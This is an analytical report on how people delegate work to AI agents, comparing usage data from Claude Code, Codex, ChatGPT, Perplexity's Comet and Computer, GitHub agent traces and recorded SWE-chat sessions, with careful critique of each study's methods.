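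### Could people let the models do more?

In the February study, Anthropic argued that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more independence than they exercise in practice. If that is right, the shift to agents could continue for some time even without better models, as people learn to delegate more.

Part of the argument rests on a comparison with tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents software tasks and times skilled people on many of the same tasks. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 this was 4 hours and 49 minutes, while even a turn at the 99.9th percentile in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

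But the two figures measure different things, as Anthropic points out. METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Assuming for illustration that Claude is seven times as fast as a person, it would do almost five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn.

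The required success rate matters even more. Few people would hand over a job that was as likely to fail as to succeed. At an 80% success rate, the estimate for Opus 4.5 drops to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| | Time for a person | Time for an agent seven times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Task that Opus 4.5 completes half the time | 4 hours 49 minutes | 41 minutes |
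| Task that it completes 80% of the time | 27 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Median turn in Claude Code | 5 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | 4 hours 54 minutes | 42 minutes |

On these assumptions, the most ambitious users were already giving Claude tasks about as long as it could complete 50% of the time. If agents were only three times as fast as people, those turns would contain about two hours of human work, and some of the gap would remain. At either speed, the median turn contains much less work than Claude could complete 80% of the time. But people often want small things, such as an explanation of a function, so a short turn isn't evidence that they are underusing the model.

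METR's tasks are also easier to hand over than most real work. They come with complete instructions and an automatic check on whether the result is right, and nobody suffers if the agent fails. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic score is used. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that the tasks agents manage in real work are much shorter than such tests imply.

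The comparison is harder still for newer models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's expanded task set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). It considers results above 16 hours unreliable with this set. Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours by May 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

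Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People could step in less and still get better results, but Anthropic released better models during those months, so the figures don't show that the earlier models could have managed with fewer interventions.

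### Steps and plans

The evidence that people could give the agent more independence than they do is strongest for execution. People refuse only 3% of permission requests, and the tester study suggests that many approvals add little protection. Anthropic reports that users of automatic mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. This could be because approvals were slowing the agent down, or because the most productive programmers switched to automatic mode first.

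Users do, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A rejection may only mean the user wants a small change, but people evidently read the plans and often want something different. Models also still do badly on some work that needs judgement. METR added tasks of this kind in November 2026, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

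The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected are also evidence against the idea that agents have a lot of unused ability. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and only 59% of the agents' code ended up in what the programmers saved to the project. Some of these corrections are matters of taste, but an agent that needs one after nearly every second prompt isn't ready to work without them. The researchers have almost the opposite worry from Anthropic's, that agents may be gaining independence faster than they are learning when to ask for help.

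Unfamiliarity with the tools can't be the main reason people keep control, because Anthropic's own researchers keep it too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an article on METR's review of the company, says that research there still advances mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic staff told METR this in 2026, when they had access to models the public didn't.

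A shortage of attention is a more likely reason. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They would gain little from an agent that can work unsupervised for longer, unless they were willing to leave more of its output unread or had a quicker way to check it.

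The turn lengths, the approval figures and the split between planning and execution all come from interactive sessions, in which a person types the prompts. They leave out work that no one is steering. Anthropic says that the non-interactive use it excluded is a substantial share of activity and that it doesn't yet have a way to measure it. Such runs may start from a script or a schedule, with nobody there to approve a step or interrupt. People have probably handed over more in these runs than in a typical interactive session, so the gap between what the models can do and what people let them do may be smaller than it appears from the interactive data.

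## How far Codex has displaced ChatGPT

OpenAI runs both ChatGPT, the best-known chat assistant, and Codex, a widely used coding agent, so its records can show how much AI use has moved from one to the other. Codex's share is much larger when measured by output than by number of users. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual users used Codex, but it produced about a sixth of the output tokens for all individual users. Among OpenAI's own staff, Codex produced nearly all output tokens.

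### ChatGPT before the shift

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline. It uses one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample came from OpenAI's personal plans and excluded business accounts, users under 18 and people who didn't let OpenAI train on their messages. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted each message by what the user wanted, with up to ten earlier messages as context.

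| Category | What the user wants | Example | All messages (%) | Work messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Information or advice | What to look for in a health plan | 49 | 35 |
| Doing | A finished piece of output | A more formal version of an email | 40 | 56 |
| Expressing | Neither | Telling ChatGPT about a bad day | 11 | 9 |

"Doing" is a broader category than the Economic Index's "automation". A request for a more formal email counts as doing whether the person accepts the first version or asks for five more. In the Index, asking for five more would usually be classified as task iteration, which is a form of augmentation.

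In July 2024, asking and doing each made up roughly 46% of messages. By late June 2025, doing had fallen to 34.6%, while asking had risen to 51.6% and expressing to 13.8%. Doing fell partly because personal use grew faster than work use. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total, and only about a third of those are doing. If the share of doing had stayed constant within both work and non-work messages, this shift would have lowered the overall share by about five percentage points, a little under half of the actual fall.

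But ChatGPT was growing so fast that the number of doing messages rose even as their share fell. Daily messages on the personal plans rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion in a year, and doing messages rose from about 200 million to about 900 million. Technical help, which includes programming and data analysis, followed the same pattern. Its share fell from 12% to around 5%, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools and agents outside ChatGPT. Some probably had, but the number of technical messages still more than doubled.

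Asking has also stayed ahead in later data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different study with the same main title, applied the three labels to conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found asking ahead throughout in all four. The main finding of OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work, where asking is still the largest category. This finding compares two settings, although the paper's title suggests a change over time.

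These figures can't show a move to agents, because they cover only ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, excludes Codex and enterprise accounts, and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. If people take their larger jobs to Codex, the share of doing in ChatGPT could fall even as they delegate more, just as the automation share on Claude.ai can fall when programmers leave for Claude Code.

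### Few users, many tokens

Johnston and colleagues compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT among individual users (on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans), organisational users (on Business and Enterprise) and OpenAI's own workers. For each group, they counted everyone active on either product in the previous 28 days and measured how many had used Codex and how much of the output came from it.

| Group | Active users who used Codex (%) | Output tokens from Codex (%) |
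|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1 | 16.5 |
| Organisational users | 17.3 | 63.3 |
| OpenAI workers | Nearly all | 99.8 |

Based on the two columns, Codex output per Codex user is about 28 times ChatGPT output per active user, assuming that 0.7% of individual users use Codex. In a group of 1,000 users with a million output tokens between them, seven would use Codex. Codex would produce 165,000 of the tokens, or about 23,600 for each of those seven, and ChatGPT would produce the other 835,000, or 835 for each of the 1,000. If the true share of Codex users were 1%, the ratio would still be about 20.

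The same calculation gives a ratio of about 10 for organisational users. The individuals who had tried Codex by June were probably keener on it than employees whose companies had provided it. But wide adoption doesn't necessarily lower the ratio, which is about 500 at OpenAI, where almost everyone uses Codex.

A ratio of 28 doesn't mean that people got 28 times as much done. In the earlier cost example, a long agent task used 30,000 output tokens and a chat answer used 500. At those rates, a Codex user who delegated one long task for every two questions the average person asked ChatGPT would generate more than 28 times as much output. Much of an agent's output is also commands and code drafts that the user never reads.

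The comparison also includes only OpenAI's products. An engineer who has ChatGPT through work but writes code with Claude Code counts as a chat-only user, so these figures understate how many of OpenAI's customers use any agent.

### Why two figures for engineers are both right

Johnston and colleagues also compared occupations at organisations with good records of job titles, using GPT-5 mini to sort the titles into roles. The median organisation had titles for 84.2% of its workers. The average engineer outside OpenAI generated 26.8% of their tokens on Codex, about five times the share at the start of the year, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of these engineers' combined tokens.

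Codex can produce most of a group's output even when most of the group uses only ChatGPT. For example, if ten engineers each produce 1 unit of output on ChatGPT, and three of them also produce 25 units each on Codex, then Codex accounts for 75 of the 85 units.

| | Codex output | ChatGPT output | Codex share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three Codex users | 25 | 1 | 96.2 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 1 | 0 |
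| All ten together | 75 | 10 | 88.2 |
| Average of the ten engineers' shares | – | – | 28.8 |

The average of the shares weights every engineer equally, so the seven who don't use Codex pull it down. They barely affect the combined share, which weights every token equally. The average is more useful for understanding how a typical engineer works, and the combined share for understanding which product generates the output.

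Because no one's share can exceed 100%, the lower average of 26.8% also means that at least 26.8% of the engineers used Codex. The true number is presumably higher, because some Codex users would still have used ChatGPT.

The gap is even wider in some other jobs. Codex produced 1.9% of the average legal worker's tokens but 17.6% of the group's total, because a few legal workers used it heavily while nearly all of their colleagues stayed with chat. The 63.3% for organisations as a whole is also a combined share, so it doesn't mean that most employees had moved to an agent.

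### What people hand to Codex

Johnston and colleagues describe Codex use as delegated production, whereas people mostly use ChatGPT for asking. That is broadly right, but they did not apply the same labels to both products. They sorted Codex requests by type of task, and one common type, code understanding, includes plain questions about how a program works. A good deal of Codex use would therefore count as asking if it were labelled the way ChatGPT use was.

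Software-related work was the most common use of Codex in all three groups. It included writing and fixing code, setting up computers, managing releases and checking changes. OpenAI's staff used Codex for more research and business tasks than outside users did. At other organisations, staff in sales, marketing and recruiting often used it to produce documents.

To measure task size, the study sampled a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. GPT-5 mini then estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI, not counting time spent waiting.

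| At least one request that would take a person | December 2025 (% of users) | May 2026 (% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 35.4 | 70.2 |
| Eight hours | 2.1 | 25.6 |

Some of the increase in the percentage of users who send at least one request for a full day's work could come from people sending more requests, even if the typical request stays the same. If one request in 100 is that large, a person who sends 10 requests has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and a person who sends 30 has about a 26% chance.

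The mix of requests must have shifted towards larger ones, at least by the model's estimates, because an increase in the number of requests can't alone explain both sets of figures. If everyone sent the same number, people would have had to send about 2.8 times as many requests in May to produce the one-hour figures, but about 14 times as many to produce the eight-hour figures.

The accuracy of those estimates is less certain. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and compared its estimates with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The correlation was 0.65, and 0.69 with the site's own difficulty scores. This shows that the model can tell easy puzzles from hard ones, but the test didn't check its estimates for tasks like a day of work on someone's accounts or an old program, which are very different from a fully described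 puzzle. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, advises readers to treat the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

The estimates also measure the work people requested, so a request to build a complete accounting system counts as many hours of work even if Codex fails at it. The most natural reading is that people became more ambitious because the agent was succeeding more often, but the data don't include success rates.

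The estimated value of an average Claude Code session rose by only 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The growth in the Codex figures is less at odds with this than it looks, because they cover each person's largest request of the month, and people can try one very large job while most of their requests stay small. Within a Codex conversation, the first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, so people seem to hand over the main job first and then ask for adjustments.

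### Agents in parallel

Users can start a second agent while waiting for the first. Johnston and colleagues counted how many agents each user ran at once in the week before June 11, ignoring overlaps of less than 30 seconds. About 64% of individual users and 67% of organisational users never ran more than one at a time, and most of the rest peaked at two. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of workers kept to one agent, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

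OpenAI had reported on June 2 that half of Codex users run several tasks at once in a given day, well above the weekly shares outside OpenAI. The daily figure may be higher because it counts only that day's users, while the weekly figure counts everyone who used Codex that week. Suppose Codex has 100 weekly users. Thirty use it every day and always run tasks in parallel, while the other 70 each use it on one day, ten per day, and run a single task. Over the week, 30% of users run tasks in parallel, but on any one day 30 of the 40 users do, or 75%.

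OpenAI hasn't explained the difference, and the two reports may also define a task differently. The weekly figure is better because the researchers say exactly what they counted. By that figure, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI were still working with one agent at a time.

Running time shows a similar split between most users and a few heavy ones. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on June 11 had it running for 2.5 hours that day. Those at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, up nearly 88% in about two months. That is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. These totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes within a turn, so some of the time may be idle. They also exclude agents that run from scripts, so the heaviest users may have delegated more than the totals show.

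### Skills

The share of Codex users who had used a skill (a set of reusable instructions) in the previous week rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. The June share was 25.7% among individuals, 30.4% in organisations and 96.2% at OpenAI.

This count is weaker evidence of changed working habits than it appears, because it includes skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, which people can use without reorganising their work. Skills that people or companies write themselves are better evidence. They were much more common in organisations than among individuals, and most common at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues suggest that organisations gain more from these skills because many of their tasks depend on house rules, such as how a team lays out its reports. One employee can also write a skill that hundreds of others use.

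### A late and fast switch at OpenAI

Within OpenAI, engineers moved to Codex gradually, while the legal and recruiting teams barely used it for months and then switched within weeks.

| Date | Codex's share of output tokens at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Until August 2025 | Under 10% for the average worker |
| December 2025 | Over half for the average engineer |
| January 2026 | Close to zero in legal and recruiting |
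| March 2026 | Over 90% for the average engineer |
| Early April 2026 | About 20% in legal and recruiting |
| Within a month | About 75% in legal and recruiting |
| June 2026 | 99% for the average engineer, over 85% for the average lawyer or recruiter |

That spring, OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback as part of a company-wide push to use Codex. Codex's April update for office work would also have mattered more to a recruiter than to an engineer, and the lawyers could learn from colleagues who had used the agent for half a year. The data can't separate these causes, but better models alone probably don't explain the timing, because the engineers had access to the same models and their pattern of use did not change in April.

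Staff also used Codex for work outside their usual jobs. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business teams did with it was engineering or coding, such as automating a routine task they would otherwise have had to give to a programmer.

Johnston and colleagues think other companies may follow OpenAI, because organisations outside it in mid-2026 looked much like OpenAI did in the second half of 2025, with engineers well ahead of everyone else. The researchers argue that the remaining gap must come from circumstances such as training, access to files and how managers organise work, since customers can use the same models.

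The argument is reasonable, but those circumstances are unusually favourable at OpenAI. Its staff have no usage limits, know the models well and work for the company that sells the product. Other employers have to pay for every long task. The legal team's switch shows how fast office workers can move when their employer pushes hard and usage is free to them. It is much weaker evidence of what will happen at a law firm without that pressure or free usage.

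Growth outside programming was rapid elsewhere too, though from a very low base. According to OpenAI, the number of people using Codex mainly for something other than software development rose 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026. OpenAI used a classifier to identify developers from their requests in the 30 days before June 11. People who had stopped using Codex before that period would have had no requests to classify. If the earlier counts excluded them, the growth would look larger than it was.

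### Replacement or addition

A rising share for Codex doesn't prove that people used ChatGPT less. If someone keeps asking ChatGPT the same questions as before and also starts giving Codex jobs that produce nine times as many tokens, Codex's share of their tokens goes from zero to 90%.

OpenAI's figures for its own staff don't show whether ChatGPT use has risen or fallen among its legal workers. The median legal worker's total output across both products was 13 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, when nearly all of it must have come from ChatGPT. OpenAI says "more than 85%" of the June output came from Codex. By a rough calculation, ChatGPT use would have grown if Codex's share was 85%, because the remaining 15% would be almost twice the November total. It would have fallen only if Codex's share was above 92%.

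Codex seems to have replaced some of engineers' ChatGPT use. Their median output rose 27-fold from November to June, when Codex produced 99% of the average engineer's tokens. ChatGPT accounted for around half of November's output, and the remaining 1% in June would equal about 27% of that November total. By this estimate, engineers' ChatGPT output fell by roughly half. The estimates for engineering and legal work both combine medians with averages, so they are approximate, but they suggest that Codex took over tasks from ChatGPT in engineering and mostly added new ones in legal work.

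Outside OpenAI, there is little sign that chat use has fallen. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise grew quickly up to March 2026 because new companies joined and existing customers used it more. Their data end before the fastest growth in Codex, so enterprise use of ChatGPT could have started to decline later. Among the general public, ChatGPT was still adding far more users than Codex in the months that followed.

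### How far to trust the token counts

Every figure on Codex's share comes from OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, stresses that all the data in the company's study are self-reported. Outsiders cannot check the counts. Two of the study's six authors, academics at Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania, worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI. But the study also includes results that are unlikely to help sell Codex, including that fewer than 1% of individual users had used it in four weeks.

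A more basic limit is that tokens measure how much a model writes. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that they are not the same as completed work, better work or economic value, and that the study doesn't directly show gains in productivity. An agent that tries five wrong fixes before finding the right one produces more tokens than one that gets it right at once, and a two-sentence answer that stops a company from signing a bad contract produces very few.

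Token counts are still useful for tracking where people send their large jobs. Codex's share of the average worker's output tokens rose from under 10% to over 85% in less than a year. That change is too large to be a measurement artifact, although nobody knows how much of the output was useful.

### The figures since June

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August, reports that Codex generated 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens in June. This matches the earlier figure of 63.3%, but both figures are for June, so they don't show whether the share was still rising. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) notes that the 64% reflects both how often people use Codex and how much output its tasks produce.

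Companies have also taken up AI unevenly, according to the August data. OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user. In June, companies in the top tenth produced 8.3 times as many tokens per user as those in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. If every company had the same number of active users and the other nine tenths matched the middle group, the top tenth would produce 48% of the tokens. OpenAI redraws the groups every month, so the wider gap doesn't mean the same companies kept pulling ahead.

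Skills look much rarer in the August figures than in the June study. They were used by 3% of weekly users at the middle group of companies and 19% at the top group, compared with 30.4% of organisational Codex users in the June study. The August percentages probably include employees who use only ChatGPT, which would explain most of the difference.

In a sample of more than 10 million messages from employees, writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and the operation of systems and agents made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Employees seem to be dividing their work between the two products more than abandoning one for the other. That could change as agents spread beyond engineering. Since February, the number of weekly Codex users had grown 108-fold in legal roles and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering, although OpenAI doesn't give the starting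 numbers.

All these Codex shares date from before July 9, when ChatGPT Work put a similar agent inside ChatGPT. OpenAI counted only Codex tokens as agentic in its 64% figure. A recruiter who gives ChatGPT Work a three-hour job is using an agent, but a comparison between Codex and ChatGPT could count that job as chat. Later figures for Codex's share will understate the move to agents unless OpenAI also counts ChatGPT Work.

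## Browser-agent logs, public code and recorded sessions

Anthropic and OpenAI can see only what people do with their own products, and they choose what to publish. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has released figures on its users. Other evidence doesn't depend on what AI companies publish. Researchers can look for signs of agents in public code, and some programmers share recordings of their sessions.

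### Who used Comet's agent

Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied people who used Perplexity's Comet browser on a desktop computer between its launch on July 9, 2025, and October 22. The overall counts cover millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. To study occupations and tasks, they drew two random samples of 100,000 people each and used software to classify their queries. They excluded business accounts and anyone who had opted out of letting Perplexity train models on their data.

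A query counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program. Web searches didn't count. Johnston and colleagues used a looser definition for ChatGPT and Codex, counting any call to an external tool as agentic.

About 55% of agentic queries were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. The largest category of use was managing documents, email and accounts (36%), followed by learning and research (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. People who worked in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's users and 26% of all Comet users, so they were only slightly more likely than others to try it. Codex and Claude Code are used mostly for coding, but a browser agent evidently attracts a wider range of people.

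People who got access to Comet on the first day made nine times as many agentic queries, on average, as those who got it when it opened to everyone on October 2. Much of that gap is probably because the first group could have used the agent for 15 weeks and the last group for three. The difference per week of access may be less than twofold.

Use of the agent was much higher in richer countries. The correlation between income per person and agent users per million people, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.85. Anthropic found that people in countries with low use of Claude automate a larger share of their conversations. The two findings are compatible, because Perplexity's figure measures how many people use an agent, while Anthropic's measures how existing users divide work between themselves and Claude.

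Yang and colleagues warn against using their results to judge the balance between automation and augmentation. Someone may do most of a job themselves and give the agent one small piece, and Comet records only that piece.

### The same request in two products

In February 2026, Perplexity released Computer, an agent that can run code, create files and act in other applications. Its older product, Search, finds information and answers questions. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two over the three months to May 27. Three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity, and it includes no competing product, as PPC Land points out in *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*.

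A simple comparison would be misleading, because people give larger jobs to an agent. The researchers therefore looked for people who had sent practically the same request to both products:

1. They drew 100,000 people who had started at least one session in each product.
2. They kept only the Computer sessions in which the agent had done something beyond finding and reading information, such as running a command or creating a file.
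3. They converted the first message of each session into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For each person, they compared the Computer messages with up to 100 recent Search messages.
4. They paired each Computer message with its closest match and kept pairs with a similarity score above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. This allows for small differences such as punctuation.
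5. They took a random sample of 10,000 pairs, which came from 8,357 people.

| | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average running time per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Median running time per session | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Average number of user messages per session | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Sessions in which the product paused for the user (%) | 0.8 | 38 |
| Sessions in which the user stopped the product (%) | 3.4 | 3.7 |

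The matching controls for the wording of the first message, but several kinds of selection remain. People usually have a reason for typing the same request twice. Some may have been testing the new product, and others may have turned to Computer because Search had given them a poor result, which would make Search look worse than it usually is. The same words can also refer to different files or lead to different follow-up requests.

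The second step removes sessions in which Computer only answered a question, but Search has no similar filter. The 26-minute figure therefore applies to sessions in which the agent acted, not to the average Computer session. The method also leaves out tasks that people would give only to an agent, and agents may be most useful for those tasks.

The study's best-known result is that Computer cuts the time for a matched task from 269 minutes to 36, an 87% reduction. The researchers estimated the 269 minutes, without timing people doing the tasks, by assigning a human time to each of Computer's actions, such as 15 minutes for writing a file, 10 for editing one and 5 for running a command. The 36 minutes is the agent's 26 minutes plus an assumed 10 minutes for the person to write the request and review the result.

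Suppose Computer writes one file, edits it four times and runs ten commands. A person with Search would need 105 minutes by this method. If six of the commands were failed attempts, they would still account for 30 of those minutes, although a skilled person might not have made those mistakes. An agent that made more failed attempts would therefore appear to save more time.

The researchers also asked a language model to estimate the human time from the request alone, and its estimates averaged 227 minutes. They calculate that Computer would still be faster on average even if their times per action were seven times too high. Computer therefore probably saves time on tasks that people would otherwise complete themselves. But some Search users may have wanted only an answer and never planned to do the other four hours of work.

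Yang and colleagues also argue that agents change what people attempt. In a separate sample of 5,000 people, 50% of Computer requests were to create something new, compared with 26% of Search requests. That sample, too, included only Computer sessions in which the agent had acted. Creating a file counted as acting, so this filter probably explains some of the gap.

Their evidence on whether agents replace chat is stronger. They compared people who started using Computer with similar people who didn't, and found that adopting it led to about one more Search query a day. That agrees with OpenAI's figures, in which ChatGPT kept growing as Codex spread.

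### Traces of agents on GitHub

Agents often leave visible signs in the projects they work on. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and Degueule, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for files that give agents instructions, and for pull requests and commits (saved sets of changes) with a known agent among their authors. It estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of the projects had used a coding agent.

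| What a programmer does | Trace | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an AGENTS.md file to the project | The file | Yes |
| Keeps such a file private by adding it to the list of files that Git should ignore | Its name in that list | Yes |
| Lets an agent sign a commit as co-author | The signature | Yes |
| Has an agent open a pull request | The agent's account name | Yes |
| Uses an agent with signatures switched off and adds no files | None | No |

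The team has repeated the analysis as agents spread. The October estimate comes from a companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). The April estimates come from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, which the team (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues) published in June 2026.

| Date of analysis | Projects | Estimated share using agents (%) |
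|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Older | 15–19 |
| February 2026 | Older | 22–29 |
| Early April 2026 | Older | 26–33 |
| Early April 2026 | Created after August 29, 2025 | 72–76 |

Adoption was more than twice as high among new projects as among older ones on the same date. The team has no earlier figure for new projects, so these results don't show how quickly adoption rose among them.

The lower estimate for new projects counts those with at least one trace. Of the 12,794 projects, 7,680 had agent files or mentioned them in the ignore list, and another 1,510 had only signed commits or pull requests, for a total of 9,190, or 72%. The higher estimate allows for missing signatures. Only 73% of the projects with agent files also had signed work, so the researchers assumed that the same share of agent users in the other projects had signed theirs. That raises the 1,510 to about 2,060 and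 the total to 76%.

Even the higher figure may be too low. In older projects, the median commit without an agent's signature added 10 lines of code. In new projects it added 29, almost as many as the median signed commit in older projects. Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people suddenly began writing three times as much per commit, and conclude that agents wrote many of the unsigned commits in new projects. They note that Claude Code's signature is easy to turn off and that some other agents may not add one.

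A trace also doesn't show how much the agent did, because one signed commit is enough for a project to count. But agent use was heavier in new projects too. Among projects with agent files, agents had signed more than a fifth of the commits in 42% of the new ones and 20% of the older ones.

### Why new projects look so different

The team's selection criteria probably exaggerate the difference. Each project needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars. Older projects had years to reach those numbers, while new ones had at most seven months, and reaching them that quickly is easier with an agent.

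Suppose people start 100 projects, 40 of them with agents. If 60% of the agent projects and 20% of the others reach the thresholds in time, the sample will contain 24 agent projects and 12 others. It will look as if 67% of new projects use agents, although the true figure is 40%.

Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their figures by age roughly indicate its size. Agent files or ignore-list entries appeared in 72% of the youngest projects, which had to be extremely active to qualify within weeks, but in only 44% of those about six months old. Some of that gap may be real, since the youngest projects also began when agents were better. But 44% is still about three times the 15% for older projects by the same measure, so selection for activity can't explain the whole difference between newer and older projects.

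Choosing an agent is also easier at the start of a project, when there are no habits or old code to work around. The choice of programming language has shifted too, with Rust about twice as common among new projects with agents as among older ones, and Java less than a quarter as common. The researchers suggest that Rust suits agents because its strict automatic checks show exactly what is wrong, which fits the earlier explanation of why agents succeeded first in programming.

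These public projects aren't a good guide to code inside companies. Many of the new ones are tools for AI agents, so their creators were unusually likely to use agents. One individual created more projects with agent traces than Microsoft did. Companies' public projects followed the general trend (33 of Microsoft's 52 new ones had agent files), but companies choose which code to publish. Their private code may be older, harder to change safely and subject to stricter review.

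Interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) support that caution. The developers interviewed usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks when working on their employers' production software. One put the usual running time at a "few dozen seconds to a minute". The median turn in Claude Code falls within that range.

### Sessions that programmers chose to record

Traces in public code show that someone used an agent, but not what they asked for or how they reacted. The SWE-chat recordings that Baumann and colleagues collected include both. Programmers with public projects install a tool from Entire.io that saves each session alongside the resulting code. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the rest used other agents,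 including Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

The researchers compared the agent's edits with the code that programmers committed. In 25% of sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding a bug. A coding agent can thus serve as little more than a chat assistant with access to the project. OpenAI's count of Codex turns without tools also suggests this.

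At the other extreme is what the researchers call vibe coding, in which the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code.

| Who wrote the committed code | Sessions (%) | Median model cost per 100 committed lines | Possible security flaws added per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 25 | $1.33 | 0.12 |
| Both | 34 | $0.92 | 0.15 |
| The agent (99% or more) | 41 | $2.71 | 0.47 |

Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. It cost about three times as much per line as shared work and introduced about three times as many possible security flaws. A scanning program identified these flaws from patterns in the code, so some may be harmless. People may also choose vibe coding for software that is more exposed to attack, such as web applications. The cost difference was less than two dollars and excludes the programmer's time, which could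 easily be worth more.

People deleted about 30% of the lines the agents wrote. The share of agent-written lines that ended up in a commit rose from 44% in the April version of the data to 59% in September. Better agents may explain some of the increase, but the number of projects also more than tripled between the two versions, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. These changes also make it hard to know how much of the growth in vibe coding reflects new habits.

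SWE-chat probably makes agents look more successful than they are, because it leaves out sessions in which the programmer gave up and committed nothing. A language model rated the success of the included sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. If a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the overall average would be 59. The programmers are also early adopters willing to publish their prompts, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project.

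### From typing code to giving instructions

One of the first large studies of how agents change programming used data from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Suproteem Sarkar (2025), of the University of Chicago, examined tens of thousands of Cursor users and found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the editor's default. This suggests that they finished more work, though pull requests vary in size and value.

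Sarkar also found that users told the agent to write code in nearly two in three opening messages, according to LeadDev. In others, they asked it to explain an error, interpret existing code or make a plan. Before agents, Cursor's users would have typed much of that code themselves or accepted it a few lines at a time. With an agent, they describe the result they want and decide whether to accept the edits.

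In SWE-chat, only 12% of prompts asked for new code, and the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18%). This is compatible with Sarkar's finding because Sarkar looked at the first message of each conversation, while Baumann and colleagues looked at every prompt. People seem to assign the main task first and then ask about the result or request changes, as Codex users do.

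More experienced developers were more likely to have Cursor's agent plan or explain before it wrote anything. This fits Anthropic's finding that people using Claude Code do most of the planning themselves.

Delegation was very uneven by mid-2026. On June 29, 81% of Cursor's heaviest users used subagents, compared with 15% of those in the middle of the range. Part of this gap comes from the ranking method, because Cursor ranks users by how many tokens they use, and subagents use a lot of tokens. OpenAI found a similar split in how many agents Codex users run at once.

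### How closely people supervise

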